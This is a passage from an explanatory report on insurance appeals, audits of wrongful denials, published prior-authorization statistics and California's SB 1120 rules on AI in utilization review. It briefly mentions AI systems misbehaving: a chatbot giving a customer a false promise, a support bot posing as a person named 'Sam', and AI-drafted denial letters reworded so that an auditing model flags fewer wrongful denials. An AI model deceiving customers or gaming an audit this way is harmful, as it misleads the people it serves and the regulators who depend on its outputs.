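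Fifteen minutes is also longer than many people will wait. The California committee cites a survey of 594 consumers in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than get an AI assistant immediately, but only about 13% of all respondents would wait 11 minutes or more. A company that answered every request in the fourteenth minute would comply with the law, but many callers would already have hung up.

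The rules are still useful despite these weaknesses, because without them a company can raise its containment rate just by hiding the option to speak to a person. California requires that option to be "simple, clear, and conspicuous", and a prosecutor can check this by opening the website. Regulators could also ask companies to report how many people request an agent, how many of those speak to one and how many come back with the same problem. A company would find it harder to improve all three numbers without helping customers.

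Human agents can also give wrong answers. The preamble to Spain's law describes customers who call repeatedly and get different, even contradictory, information from staff who sometimes have no specific training. In the Alibaba trial, many customers who had dealt with human agents came back with the same problem.

A right to a person also doesn't help customers who don't realize they need one. Moffatt spoke to an Air Canada agent on the day of the chat to ask how large the discount would be. There is no evidence that they discussed whether Moffatt could claim it after the trip, and Moffatt had little reason to ask, because the bot had already answered that question. California's ban on bots that pose as people might have helped the Cursor user, who couldn't tell from the email that "Sam" wasn't a person.

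## Appeals, and what reversal rates can and cannot show

A patient whose insurer refuses care gets a denial notice and can appeal it, while a customer who believes a chatbot's wrong answer has nothing to appeal. Most public figures on how often insurers get a decision wrong come from appeals, even though few patients file one.

### The stages of appeal

Medicare Advantage members have five levels of appeal, set out on Medicare's website in *Appeals in Medicare health plans*. The insurer handles the first. If it refuses again, it must send the case to an independent reviewer who works for Medicare, even if the patient doesn't ask it to.

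| Level | Who decides | Time to file | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The insurer | 65 days | 30 days before treatment, 60 days for a bill, 72 hours if urgent |
| 2 | An independent reviewer | Automatic | Same as level 1 |
| 3 | An administrative law judge or attorney, if at least $200 is in dispute | 60 days | No statutory limit |
| 4 | The Medicare Appeals Council | 60 days | No statutory limit |

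The fifth level is a federal court, which hears disputes over at least $1,960. CMS's *Medicare Managed Care (Part C)*, a flow chart of the process for 2026, shows no time limits for levels 3 and 4.

Patients whose nursing home coverage is about to end have a faster way to appeal. If they file in time, they can appeal directly to a Quality Improvement Organization, another kind of independent reviewer, instead of the insurer, according to CMS's *Beneficiary Family Centered Care-Quality Improvement Organization (BFCC-QIO) Review*.

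In private plans, the first appeal also goes to the insurer. According to HealthCare.gov's *Internal appeals*, the insurer has 30 days to answer if the treatment hasn't happened yet and 60 days if it has. The patient then has four months to request external review. The reviewer must decide within 45 days, or 72 hours in urgent cases, and the insurer must accept the result. The fee can't exceed $25, according to *External Review*. But hardly anyone requests external review, and it may not help someone whose insurer denied a claim over a missing form, because it mainly covers disputes over medical judgment and experimental treatment.

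### How many people appeal, and how many win

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, according to KFF.

The figures are very different for plans that people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace created by the Affordable Care Act. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counted about 85 million denied claims from in-network doctors and hospitals, or 19% of all in-network claims. Patients appealed roughly 263,000 of these denials, about 0.3%, and insurers upheld their decision in 66% of the appeals. At least 5,881 cases went to external review, about one for every 14,500 denials.

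The marketplace figures cover bills for care that patients have already received, while the Medicare Advantage figures cover requests for approval before care. Many marketplace denials also give little basis for an appeal. Only 5% of the reasons insurers gave were medical necessity, while 25% were administrative problems such as duplicate or late claims.

Marketplace insurers reverse 34% of appealed denials, and Medicare Advantage insurers reverse 81%. An insurer can lower its reversal rate by making fewer mistakes or by refusing to correct them, so these figures don't show that marketplace insurers decide more accurately.

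### What the figures allow anyone to infer

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 120 of them, and the insurer reverses 96. Assume for now that appeals always reach the right answer. Then 96 denials were wrong and 24 were right, but nobody has checked the other 880. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.6%, if all 880 were right, to 97.6%, if all 880 were wrong.

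In general, if patients appeal a share a of denials and win a share r of the appeals, the wrongful share W of all denials satisfies

a × r ≤ W ≤ a × r + (1 − a)

The distance between the two limits is 1 − a, the share of denials that nobody appealed. A change in the reversal rate moves both limits by the same amount, so it can't bring them closer. The table applies the formula to published figures. Its last two rows use data from the health department's inspector general.

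| Denials in 2024 | Appeal rate | Reversal rate | Wrongful share, at least | Wrongful share, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorization | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing home admission | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term acute care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13.0% | 77.0% |

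The lower limits still matter. For Medicare Advantage, 9.3% of 4.1 million denials is about 380,000 in a single year.

The upper limit is lower if we assume that people tend to appeal the denials they are most likely to win. Unappealed denials would then be wrong no more often than appealed ones, so the wrongful share of all denials couldn't exceed the reversal rate. For Medicare Advantage, that share would be between 9.3% and 80.7%. But the assumption fails if many people with strong cases are too sick to appeal or don't know that they can.

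The trend since 2019 is weak evidence about the denials that nobody appeals. The appeal rate rose by about half, yet insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials every year. If the additional appeals had been much weaker, the reversal rate should have fallen. Many of the denials that patients used to accept could therefore probably have been overturned, unless insurers were also denying different kinds of requests by 2024.

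### Why an insurer reverses its own denial

A reversal doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake. As KFF points out, the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied with the appeal. The patient qualified all along, but the reviewer couldn't have known that from the file. If half the reversals in Medicare Advantage happened for this reason, the share of denials known to be wrong on the evidence the insurer had would drop from 9.3% to about 4.6%, though patients would still have waited for care their plans covered.

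Insurers also have a reason to reverse their own denials on appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) explains that a plan's star rating, Medicare's published quality score, falls if the insurer upholds a denial and the independent reviewer disagrees. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it easier to reverse the denials that people challenge than to risk a lower rating.

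UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the nursing home admission denials that people appealed, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Either a policy of conceding almost every appeal or a large number of bad denials could produce that figure. The American Hospital Association reported that reversal rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86%. Differences that large are hard to interpret without rereading the files.

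Independent reviewers see only denials that insurers have upheld. The Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals*, which covers 2016 to 2022, reports that the reviewer reversed about 4% of denials for nursing home services at this second level of appeal. The 95% reversal rate in the table comes from insurers' own decisions on admissions in 2024, so the periods and services don't match exactly. But a gap that wide suggests reversal rates depend heavily on which cases reach the reviewer.

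Appeals can also uphold a wrong denial, as Cigna's internal appeal did with van Terheyden's blood test. Because appeals can err in both directions, the limits in the table, though wide, are still too narrow if "wrongful" means a denial that a perfect reviewer would overturn.

### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

The best-known number about AI in health insurance comes from the lawsuit over nH Predict. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2023), the estates of Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff alleged that UnitedHealth used the model knowing it had "a 90% error rate". UnitedHealth denies using the tool to make coverage decisions.

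The complaint bases the figure on an allegation that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. It alleges this "upon information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe it but don't claim to know it firsthand. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats the figure and adds that insurers reverse over 80% of prior authorization denials on appeal.

Both complaints also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. We can infer very little about accuracy from the two numbers. Out of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18, and nobody would have checked the other 9,980. The share of denials that were wrongful could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

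The 0.2% appeal rate doesn't describe nH Predict's patients either. The complaint took it from *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021* (Pollitz, Lo and colleagues, 2023), a KFF brief about people who bought their own coverage on HealthCare.gov. Medicare Advantage members appeal far more often. But even at the 18% appeal rate for nursing home admissions, a 90% reversal rate would mean that between 16.2% and 98.2% of denials were wrongful.

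A rate of reversed denials also doesn't measure how often the software is wrong. nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need, and many of its estimates may never lead to a denial. A physician may also deny coverage without relying on the estimate.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), a report by the health department's inspector general, provides better data, covering 19 insurers in June 2024. naviHealth, which runs nH Predict, handled half of all requests for nursing home admission. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that people appealed.

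That finding concerns admissions, so it doesn't directly support the plaintiffs' number. The lawsuit mainly claims that UnitedHealth ended stays too early, and UnitedHealth has sworn that its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization in May 2023. The HHS inspector general still concluded that some patients had been refused necessary care at first, and worried about the denials that nobody appealed. It asked CMS to fix whatever was going wrong in the first reviews, and CMS neither clearly agreed nor disagreed.

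For patients already in a nursing home, the closest figure comes from Acentra, a Quality Improvement Organization. It sided with the patient in 48% of appeals after a Medicare Advantage plan ended coverage, according to the American College of Physician Advisors' *News to Note* (2026). This covers all the insurers whose cases Acentra reviews, not only those that use naviHealth. Losing about half of these appeals is a poor record for the insurers, but 48% is well below 90%, and it also excludes patients who went home without appealing.

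### Who appeals, and why most people don't

Many patients don't know they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of insured adults thought they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% weren't sure. Among people with marketplace plans, only 34% knew they had this right. One in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the previous year had filed a formal appeal.

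Appeal rates and outcomes also vary with income. Michal Horný, a health policy researcher at UMass Amherst, studied denied claims for preventive care that should have been free and for services that patients can compare by price. People with household incomes below $50,000, and their doctors, challenged denials less often than people with higher incomes, according to the university. Patients in low-income households won about 48% of the time, compared with 52% for those in households above $100,000, Periop Leader (2025) reported.

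A successful challenge saved the patient $136 on average. In NEPM's *Low income patients more likely to have health claims denied* (2025), Horný said that "a person who works at an Amazon warehouse or at a Starbucks" can't spend an hour on the phone with a robot to get a denial reversed. Horný's other research found that low-income patients and patients of color were 43% more likely to be denied in the first place, and suggested that understaffed billing offices were part of the reason.

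*Rationing by Inconvenience*, a study of how denials burden patients, found that people who underestimated their chance of winning were less likely to appeal. Among those who appealed, Black patients on Medicaid and patients in worse health were less likely to win. The sickest patients may have the most to gain from an appeal but are the least able to spend a week collecting records.

Doctors and hospitals can appeal on a patient's behalf, but they have to pay staff to do it. *Variation in medical claim denials* cites research that put the cost of appeals at about half the revenue in dispute. At that cost, a hospital that expects to win fewer than half its appeals loses money by filing them.

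Appealed denials are not a random sample, and the bias could run either way. In Horný's study, minority patients contested fewer denials but won more of them, perhaps because they challenged only the most obvious mistakes. If so, the reversal rate would be higher than the wrongful share among the denials they accepted. Low-income workers who have strong cases but no free time during the day to appeal would bias the rate downward, because their wrongful denials are left out of it.

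### What it costs to win

A reversal counts in the statistics as a corrected mistake, whether it took a day or two months. A patient who wins at the second level of a standard Medicare Advantage appeal may have waited up to 60 days for decisions alone. Initial denials delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, according to the KFF analysis of the inspector general's reports. Many patients spent those days in the hospital, and many Medicare Advantage plans charge members for each day there.

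Some nursing home patients, like Gary Bent, win an appeal and then face another denial. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026), a nonprofit that helps patients with appeals, described a woman with serious wounds who left the nursing home after repeated denials. Her wounds got worse and she lost a leg. In the records, her departure would look the same as a recovered patient's. One case can't show that longer coverage would have saved her leg, or how often patients give up.

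Acentra's figures suggest that these disputes are concentrated in private plans. Between May 2024 and April 2025, 93% of its nursing home appeals came from Medicare Advantage members, who made up 51.6% of people on Medicare in its states. A Medicare Advantage member was about 12 times as likely to appeal as someone in traditional Medicare, where no insurer decides when to stop paying. Appeals have risen 198% since August 2019, while the number of people on Medicare grew 10%, according to Acentra Health's *Case Review Connections*. Medicare Advantage also accounts for a higher proportion of repeat appeals.

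### AI that writes the appeal

Appeal letters are tedious to write and follow a predictable form, so they suit language models. By July 2024, doctors were using AI to draft them in seconds, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why prior authorization could become an AI 'arms race'*. Slashdot's *AI Arms Race Emerging Between Patients and Health Insurers* describes two free tools for patients, Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health, which turn an uploaded denial letter into a customized appeal that cites the relevant regulations and makes the case that the treatment is necessary.

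The most thorough academic treatment is a January 2026 article in *Health Affairs* by Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and three colleagues. It covers AI in utilization review, which means an insurer's checks on whether care is necessary before, during or after treatment. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a summary of the article for policymakers, that concrete evidence of how much insurers and doctors use these tools, and how well the tools work, "remains scarce".

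A success rate from one of the companies would be weak evidence that its tool helps patients. If patients using the tool won 80% of their Medicare Advantage appeals, they would be doing no better than average, and they might have had unusually strong cases. A fair test would offer the tool to a random half of patients with new denials and compare how many in each half got the care.

Mello and colleagues see value in software that can pull the relevant facts out of a medical record, flag the denials an insurer is most likely to reverse, and turn a confusing explanation of benefits into plain language. It can also complete the original request properly, so that the patient doesn't need to appeal. If appeals become easy, insurers may hesitate to issue denials they can't defend, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026).

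A tool that predicts which appeals will succeed is trained on insurers' past decisions. Suppose an insurer reverses 60% of appealed denials for MRI scans but only 5% for nerve tests, because it resists reconsidering nerve tests. The tool will recommend that doctors appeal the scans and skip the nerve tests. The insurer then faces fewer challenges to the denials it was least willing to reconsider.

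The article also describes risks on the insurer's side. A reviewer who reads an AI summary may have the "right" answer in mind before looking at the evidence. A model may lack facts that doctors rarely record, such as whether anyone at home can help the patient. Staff may not recognize details that AI has invented. One large insurer has adopted about 1,000 AI tools, which Mello and colleagues consider too many to oversee properly. They want insurers to attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals and that clinicians assess complex requests without an AI summary recommending denial.

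### A restored check or an automated contest

In 2024, Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, predicted a stalemate: "Their AI will deny our AI, and we'll go back and forth." The Peterson Health Technology Institute has since warned that "bot wars" are inflating medical costs, according to *The AI Arms Race* (Pennic, 2026). Insurers blame doctors' documentation software for encouraging inflated bills, according to *'Risks of supercharged flaws' persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say* (Becker's Payer Issues). Jeff Levin-Scherz of Harvard also warned that AI could make it easier to request treatment that patients don't need. The insurers' trade group told the news service Stateline that AI makes claims management "faster and more effective for patients and providers" (reprinted in *AI vs. AI*, Kiowa County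 Press).

In the earlier example of a $200 test, wrong batch denials became unprofitable when half of patients appealed, but that assumed each appeal cost the insurer $300 to handle. The insurer can lower that cost by automating its replies too. The table shows the insurer's gain from one wrong denial if every appeal succeeds.

| Share who appeal | Each appeal costs the insurer $300 | Each appeal costs the insurer $5 |
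|---|---|---|
| 5% | $174 | $189 |
| 50% | −$51 | $97 |

When replies are inexpensive, the insurer still makes money on wrong denials if half of patients appeal, and it would start to lose money only if about 97% did. Patients who use the tools would get their $200 back, but those who never appeal would keep paying, and the research on who appeals suggests that many of them would be poor. At a 50% appeal rate, a penalty of about $200 for each reversed denial would eliminate the insurer's $97 gain.

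More appeals would also improve the evidence, even if insurers kept making the same mistakes. If the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage rose from 11.5% to 50%, the gap between the lowest and highest possible share of wrongful denials would shrink from 88.5 percentage points to 50. Reaching that rate in 2024 would have taken about 1.6 million more appeals. An auditor could narrow the range much further by reviewing a few thousand randomly chosen denials, without waiting for patients to appeal.

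## Audits and published denial statistics

To learn how many denials are wrongful, someone has to re-read a random sample of them, including those that nobody appealed. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), an audit of 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), is the model for this. It covers decisions from the first week of June 2019, so it can't show how accurate insurers are today.

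### How experts re-read the denials

The insurers listed all 282,830 denials they had issued that week. HHS OIG grouped them by type of denial and by how many each insurer had issued, then randomly drew 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials. It dropped 70 that didn't belong in the study, such as denials of duplicate bills and of extra benefits that traditional Medicare doesn't cover. That left 247 prior authorization denials and 183 payment denials.

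Medical billing specialists checked every file against the rule the insurer had cited. In 162 cases the answer depended on a medical judgment, so a physician also read the patient's records. If that physician thought the care was unnecessary, the denial normally counted as correct. If the physician thought it was necessary, a panel of three physicians had to agree before HHS OIG would count the denial as a mistake. The audit may have missed some wrongful denials because it required more agreement to reject a denial than to uphold it.

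| | Prior authorization denials | Payment denials |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible denials that week | 12,273 | 160,378 |
| Share that met the rules for approval | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 8.9% to 19.3% | 11.7% to 26.8% |
| Share that met the rules and that insurers reversed within three months | 2.8% | 6.3% |

If every week of 2019 had been like that one, these insurers would have refused about 85,000 authorization requests and 1.5 million claims that met the rules.

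Within three months, the insurers had corrected about a fifth of the wrongful authorization denials and a third of the wrongful payment denials. In the sample, they reversed every wrongful authorization denial that someone appealed, so the ones that remained were those nobody had appealed.

Many of the wrongful authorization denials came from requirements that insurers had added to Medicare's own. One insurer refused a walker for a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Another wouldn't approve a chest CT scan without an X-ray first, although the physicians thought the patient needed the scan to rule out an aneurysm.

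CMS told HHS OIG that insurers may add evidence-based criteria that don't contradict Medicare's. The guidance was so vague that HHS OIG couldn't tell whether CMS would object to some of these denials, so the 13% is best understood as the share of refused requests that traditional Medicare would probably have covered. CMS agreed to write clearer guidance.

Most of the wrongful payment denials in the sample happened because staff overlooked something or software was badly programmed. One insurer refused a $108 claim because its system picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider, which made the provider look out-of-network. After HHS OIG asked for the file, the insurer found that the same error might have affected 163 other payment requests.

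HHS OIG pointed out that a system error can do more harm than a reviewer's mistake because it repeats until someone notices. This is evidence that automation can spread errors, though the audit didn't measure whether software caused more wrongful denials overall than people did. Repetition also helps auditors find errors, since a single file led to 163 others.

### How many files an auditor needs

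A random sample selects denials regardless of whether the patient knew about appeals or was well enough to file one. A sample of 247 files could therefore narrow the likely share of wrongful denials to a range of about 10 percentage points, while appeal data from millions of denials left a range of almost 90.

For a simple random sample, the number of files needed is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

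Here p is the expected rate, e is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. To estimate a rate of 13% to within 4 percentage points, an auditor needs 272 files. The total number of denials hardly affects the sample size once it is large, so 272 files would also have been enough to audit the 300,000 claims that Cigna's doctors denied through PxDx in two months.

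More detailed questions need more files.

| What the auditor wants to know | Files needed |
|---|---|
| One wrongful share of about 13%, to within 4 points | 272 |
| The same share, to within 2 points | 1,087 |
| A separate share for each of 15 insurers, to within 4 points | 4,080 |
| Whether the share rose from 13% to 18% after an insurer automated, with an 80% chance of detecting the rise | About 820 from before and 820 from after |

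The test in the last row checks whether automation made wrongful denials more common. None of the companies in the earlier cases has published such a test, but an insurer that keeps its old files could still run one.

HHS OIG's margins of error were wider than the formula would give, partly because it limited the paperwork for the insurers with the most denials by taking relatively few files from them. Each authorization file from the two insurers with the most denials represented about 104 denials, compared with 21 for each file from the nine with the fewest. The auditors also had to rely on the records insurers sent them.

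Auditors who sample only denials will miss care that doctors never requested and bills that an insurer paid but should have refused. They can look for unjustified payments by sampling approvals. *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*, published by Becker's Payer Issues, reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade group, cites an HHS OIG estimate, based on a sample, that Medicare paid rehabilitation hospitals $5.7 billion for unnecessary care.

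### The inspector general's 2026 reports

HHS OIG's two June 2026 reports on care after a hospital stay cover insurers with about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollment, according to PALTmed (2026). The reports compare denial and reversal rates from June 2024 but do not estimate how many denials broke the rules, so they don't update the 13% figure.

HHS OIG found that insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. naviHealth's policy of sending most of these residents' requests to physicians may still have contributed to the gap, although STAT reported that the policy had ended seven months earlier. Residents may also have qualified for skilled care less often.

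AHIP objected that the reports lacked context, since insurers also deny requests because a provider is out-of-network or a document is missing. That is a fair criticism of any denial rate. Re-reading a sample of the files would show how much of the reported rates these reasons explain.

HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* recommends that CMS collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor that decided it. The recommendation is still open, with an update due on December 7, 2026.

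### What insurers must now publish

Since 2026, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and HealthCare.gov insurers to post yearly prior authorization statistics on their websites, along with a list of the services that need approval. Prescription drugs are exempt. KFF collected the first releases, which cover 2025, from the largest insurers.

The right-hand column of the table lists ways an insurer could improve each number without making better decisions. Insurers are not known to have done any of these things.

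| Required measure | Medicare Advantage, 2025 | How to improve the number alone |
|---|---|---|
| Standard requests approved and denied | 12% denied | Require approval for more services that nearly always get it |
| Urgent requests approved and denied | 10% denied | Count partial approvals as approvals |
| Standard requests approved after appeal | 67% of those appealed | Concede every appeal, or uphold more denials if a low rate looks better |
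| Median response time | 1 day standard, 0.4 days urgent | Answer easy requests immediately and let hard ones wait |
| Average response time | Not in KFF's analysis | Deny incomplete requests at once instead of waiting for records |
| Requests approved after an extended review | Reported inconsistently | Deny doubtful requests instead of taking more time |

In Medicaid managed care, where private insurers run the coverage, insurers denied 14% of standard requests and reversed 47% of the denials that people appealed. On HealthCare.gov, they denied 18% and reversed 43%.

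Much of the apparent rise in the Medicare Advantage denial rate, from the 7.7% that KFF reported for 2024 to 12%, may come from how the rates were averaged. Insurers didn't have to publish the number of requests, so KFF weighted their percentages by membership. Suppose two insurers have equal membership. One decides three requests per member and denies 4.2%, as Elevance did in 2024, and the other decides one per member and denies 12.8%, as UnitedHealth did that year. Their average denial rate is 8.5% when weighted by members and about 6.4% when weighted by requests.

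The way a plan categorizes decisions can change its denial rate just as much. Wisconsin DHS's *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting Year 2025* lists 4.0% of standard requests as denied and another 5.9% as partially denied. A plan that combined the two would report a denial rate of 9.8% for the same decisions. A patient who asks for 30 therapy sessions and gets 10 may see little difference between a partial denial and a denial.

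The appeal measure is even easier to misread. CMS's guide for insurers, *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting*, gives an example with 50,000 requests and 5,000 appeals, of which 3,000 succeed. The correct figure is 60% of appeals, but dividing by all requests would give 6%. Med-QUEST, Hawaii's Medicaid program, published a figure of 0.07%, probably by dividing by all requests. An insurer that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

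Median response times give little information about the longest waits. If software approves 51 of 100 requests within a minute and the other 49 take 13 days each, the median is at most one minute, but the average is more than six days. Med-QUEST's standard requests had a median of one day and an average of four. The Ohio Department of Medicaid reported a median of zero days for urgent requests because it records any same-day answer as zero.

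Statistics on decision times can miss long delays. If an insurer denies a request on day one because a record is missing, then approves a new request on day ten, its statistics may show two quick decisions. In a July 2025 KFF poll, 24% of insured adults said that in the previous two years their insurer had delayed care they wanted.

The statistics are more useful when they are detailed. Massachusetts ordered insurers to submit counts for each category of service in 2025, and found some services with many requests and high approval rates. The state could see from these counts that some reviews rarely changed anything, without knowing whether each decision was right. It then banned prior authorization for a wide range of in-network care, including physical therapy and scans for cancer patients.

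CMS (2026) has proposed making all these insurers publish counts as well as percentages, and report how many requests stay denied after an appeal. CMS's *Prior Authorization API* page, last updated on September 21, still listed the changes as proposed. The changes would not require a breakdown by service, and neither the current nor the proposed measures include the share of denials that broke the coverage rules. Private employers' self-funded plans publish nothing comparable.

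### What regulators examine

Each year CMS audits a selection of Medicare Advantage insurers. It checks the accuracy of a sample of their denials and can order corrections or impose fines. In 2015 it cited more than half of the contracts it audited for inappropriate denials. CMS published its latest audit and enforcement report on July 27, 2026, according to ASHE, a professional society for hospital engineers. But HHS OIG noted in 2022 that CMS doesn't use these audits to calculate a rate of inappropriate denials, so nobody can track that rate from year to year.

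HHS OIG suggested that CMS focus its audits on services with a history of wrongful denials. Auditors would find more mistakes per file that way, but CMS couldn't use a sample chosen for likely mistakes to estimate the error rate for all denials. It would need a separate random sample for that.

State regulators have started to examine the AI itself. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) issued a model bulletin that tells insurers to keep a written program governing their use of AI. Each state can choose to adopt the bulletin, and according to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026), 23 states and Washington, D.C., had done so by early 2026. Twelve states also began piloting the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, which gives examiners a standard way to ask insurers about their AI and how they manage its risks.

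PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) described AI governance at the NAIC's August meeting as moving "from the policy manual into the examination file". In September, the NAIC expanded its pilot for evaluating insurers' AI to include machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*.

An insurer can have a written policy, a committee and a complete inventory of its software, and still refuse care that its plans cover. Examiners who ask about AI could miss EviCore's changes to its threshold or naviHealth's staff targets, and an insurer might leave a list like PxDx out of its answers. State examiners also have little power over self-funded plans or Medicare Advantage.

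### Using AI to audit decisions

Physicians are expensive, so regulators and insurers may want to use software to re-read denials. A language model could compare every denied request, including those nobody appealed, with the coverage rules. Its value would depend on which rules it used. If it had applied the insurers' own criteria in 2019, it would have accepted the refusals of the walker and the CT scan.

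Software that predicts which denials an insurer will reverse would be a poor substitute for an audit, because it would tend to miss the wrongful denials that the insurer refuses to reverse. A proper test of an AI auditor would compare its answers with those of experts who have read the same files.

HHS OIG's 247 authorization files would be a start for testing software that detects wrongful denials, but if 13% of the denials were wrongful, that is only about 33 cases. With so few cases, software that caught 80% of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from roughly 66% to 94%.

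Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, of which 1,300 are wrongful. The software flags 80% of the wrongful denials and, by mistake, 10% of the correct ones. Of its 1,910 flags, 1,040 are right. If people read all the flagged files, they find 1,040 patients to help, about four times as many as they would find by reading 1,910 files at random.

It is less good at measuring the wrongful share, because it flags 19.1% of denials when only 13% are wrongful. An auditor can correct for this with

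W = (F − b) / (s − b)

where F is the share of all denials that the software flags, s is the share of wrongful denials it catches, and b is the share of correct denials it flags by mistake. In the example, (0.191 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) gives the right answer, 13%.

If regulators fined insurers according to that estimate, an insurer could reword its denial letters so that the software flagged fewer of them. The software might then catch only 40% of the wrongful denials instead of 80%.

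| | Before the fines | After the insurer adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Wrongful denials flagged | 1,040 | 520 |
| Correct denials flagged | 870 | 870 |
| Estimated wrongful share | 13% | 5.6% |

The score improves by more than half, but no patient is better off. The same thing happens without the insurer intending it if the insurer uses AI to draft letters and keeps whichever wording is flagged least often.

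Reviewers could catch the change by re-reading 272 randomly chosen denials. They would find that about 13% were wrongful, give or take 4 points, which is clearly inconsistent with 5.6%. They could also use the files to estimate how much the software now misses. For this to work, the insurer must not choose the reviewers or know in advance which files they will read. HHS OIG requested its files three months after the decisions, too late for insurers to take extra care with them. Some insurers found their mistakes while preparing the files and reversed the denials, but HHS OIG still counted the original decisions as wrongful.

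The reviewers' independence matters most when money depends on the result, as it does to a small extent with WISeR's quality scores. An insurer facing large fines might still lobby for looser coverage rules or send less complete records. But it would have a harder time fooling a physician who reads the whole file than a program whose flags it can study.

Call centers have the same problem with less at stake. Supervisors traditionally listened to a small sample of calls, but newer software can transcribe and score all of them, so it could find a rare but serious mistake that a sample would miss. A program that compared each of the Air Canada chatbot's answers with the page it linked to might have caught the false promise to Jake Moffatt before he bought a ticket.

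Many behaviors that are easy to score, such as apologizing or offering further help, are also easy to fake. If the score affects pay, agents will learn the phrases that raise it, and a chatbot can produce them in every conversation. Even honest ratings can improve without a significant drop in repeat contacts, as happened at Alibaba.

A company could check its scores by following up with a random sample of customers, including those who hung up. Someone other than the agent's manager should choose the sample, and the answers shouldn't affect the agent's pay, or agents will start asking customers for a good review.

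## Laws that require a human to review AI denials

An audit finds wrongful denials months after patients receive them. A growing number of states have tried to prevent such denials by requiring a clinician to make every refusal based on medical necessity. The main example is California's SB 1120, which passed the state senate 37 to 0 and took effect in January 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1120* (2024), accepted that AI can be far more accurate than people but warned that it can hide bias behind "the guise of mathematical neutrality".

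### What SB 1120 requires

The law applies to California's managed care plans and health insurers, and to any contractor that reviews requests for them, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024). It covers reviews before, during and after treatment. It doesn't apply to Medicare Advantage, which follows federal rules, or to most self-funded employer plans, because ERISA exempts them from state insurance law.

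SB 1120 kept California's existing rule that only a licensed, competent health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. It added rules for any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", a phrase broad enough to include a lookup table like Cigna's PxDx list. Such software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician must decide by "reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history "as applicable" and the patient's individual circumstances.

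The law is less clear about whether software may approve care by itself. The ban covers only denying, delaying and modifying care, which suggests that automatic approvals are legal. But the next sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, and an approval is arguably such a determination. If automatic approvals are legal, the law may not cover a threshold like EviCore's, which only determines which requests people review, unless a court counts the wait for a reviewer as a delay.

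The law also requires a tool to use the patient's own history and circumstances and forbids it to rely "solely on a group dataset". A program like nH Predict, which compares a patient with six million others, might still comply, because it starts from the patient's own diagnosis, age and living situation. Plans must periodically review a tool's results and revise the tool to maximize accuracy. They must also ensure that it doesn't "directly or indirectly cause harm to the enrollee", a standard that few tools could meet if one wrongful denial counts as harm.

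When a health plan refuses care, its letter to the doctor must include the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible. If the patient is already receiving the care, the health plan can't stop it until the treating doctor knows of the decision and has agreed to a suitable care plan. Unlike a second signature at the insurer, this requirement gives the patient's own doctor some power over when care stops.

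The state regulator must check managed care plans' compliance during its periodic inspections and can impose a penalty for each failure, though the section sets no amount. A willful violation by a plan is a crime (California Legislature, 2025). The section doesn't give patients their own right to sue, but the plaintiffs in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* are using California's Unfair Competition Law to enforce the older rule about licensed professionals.

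### The federal rules for Medicare Advantage and employers

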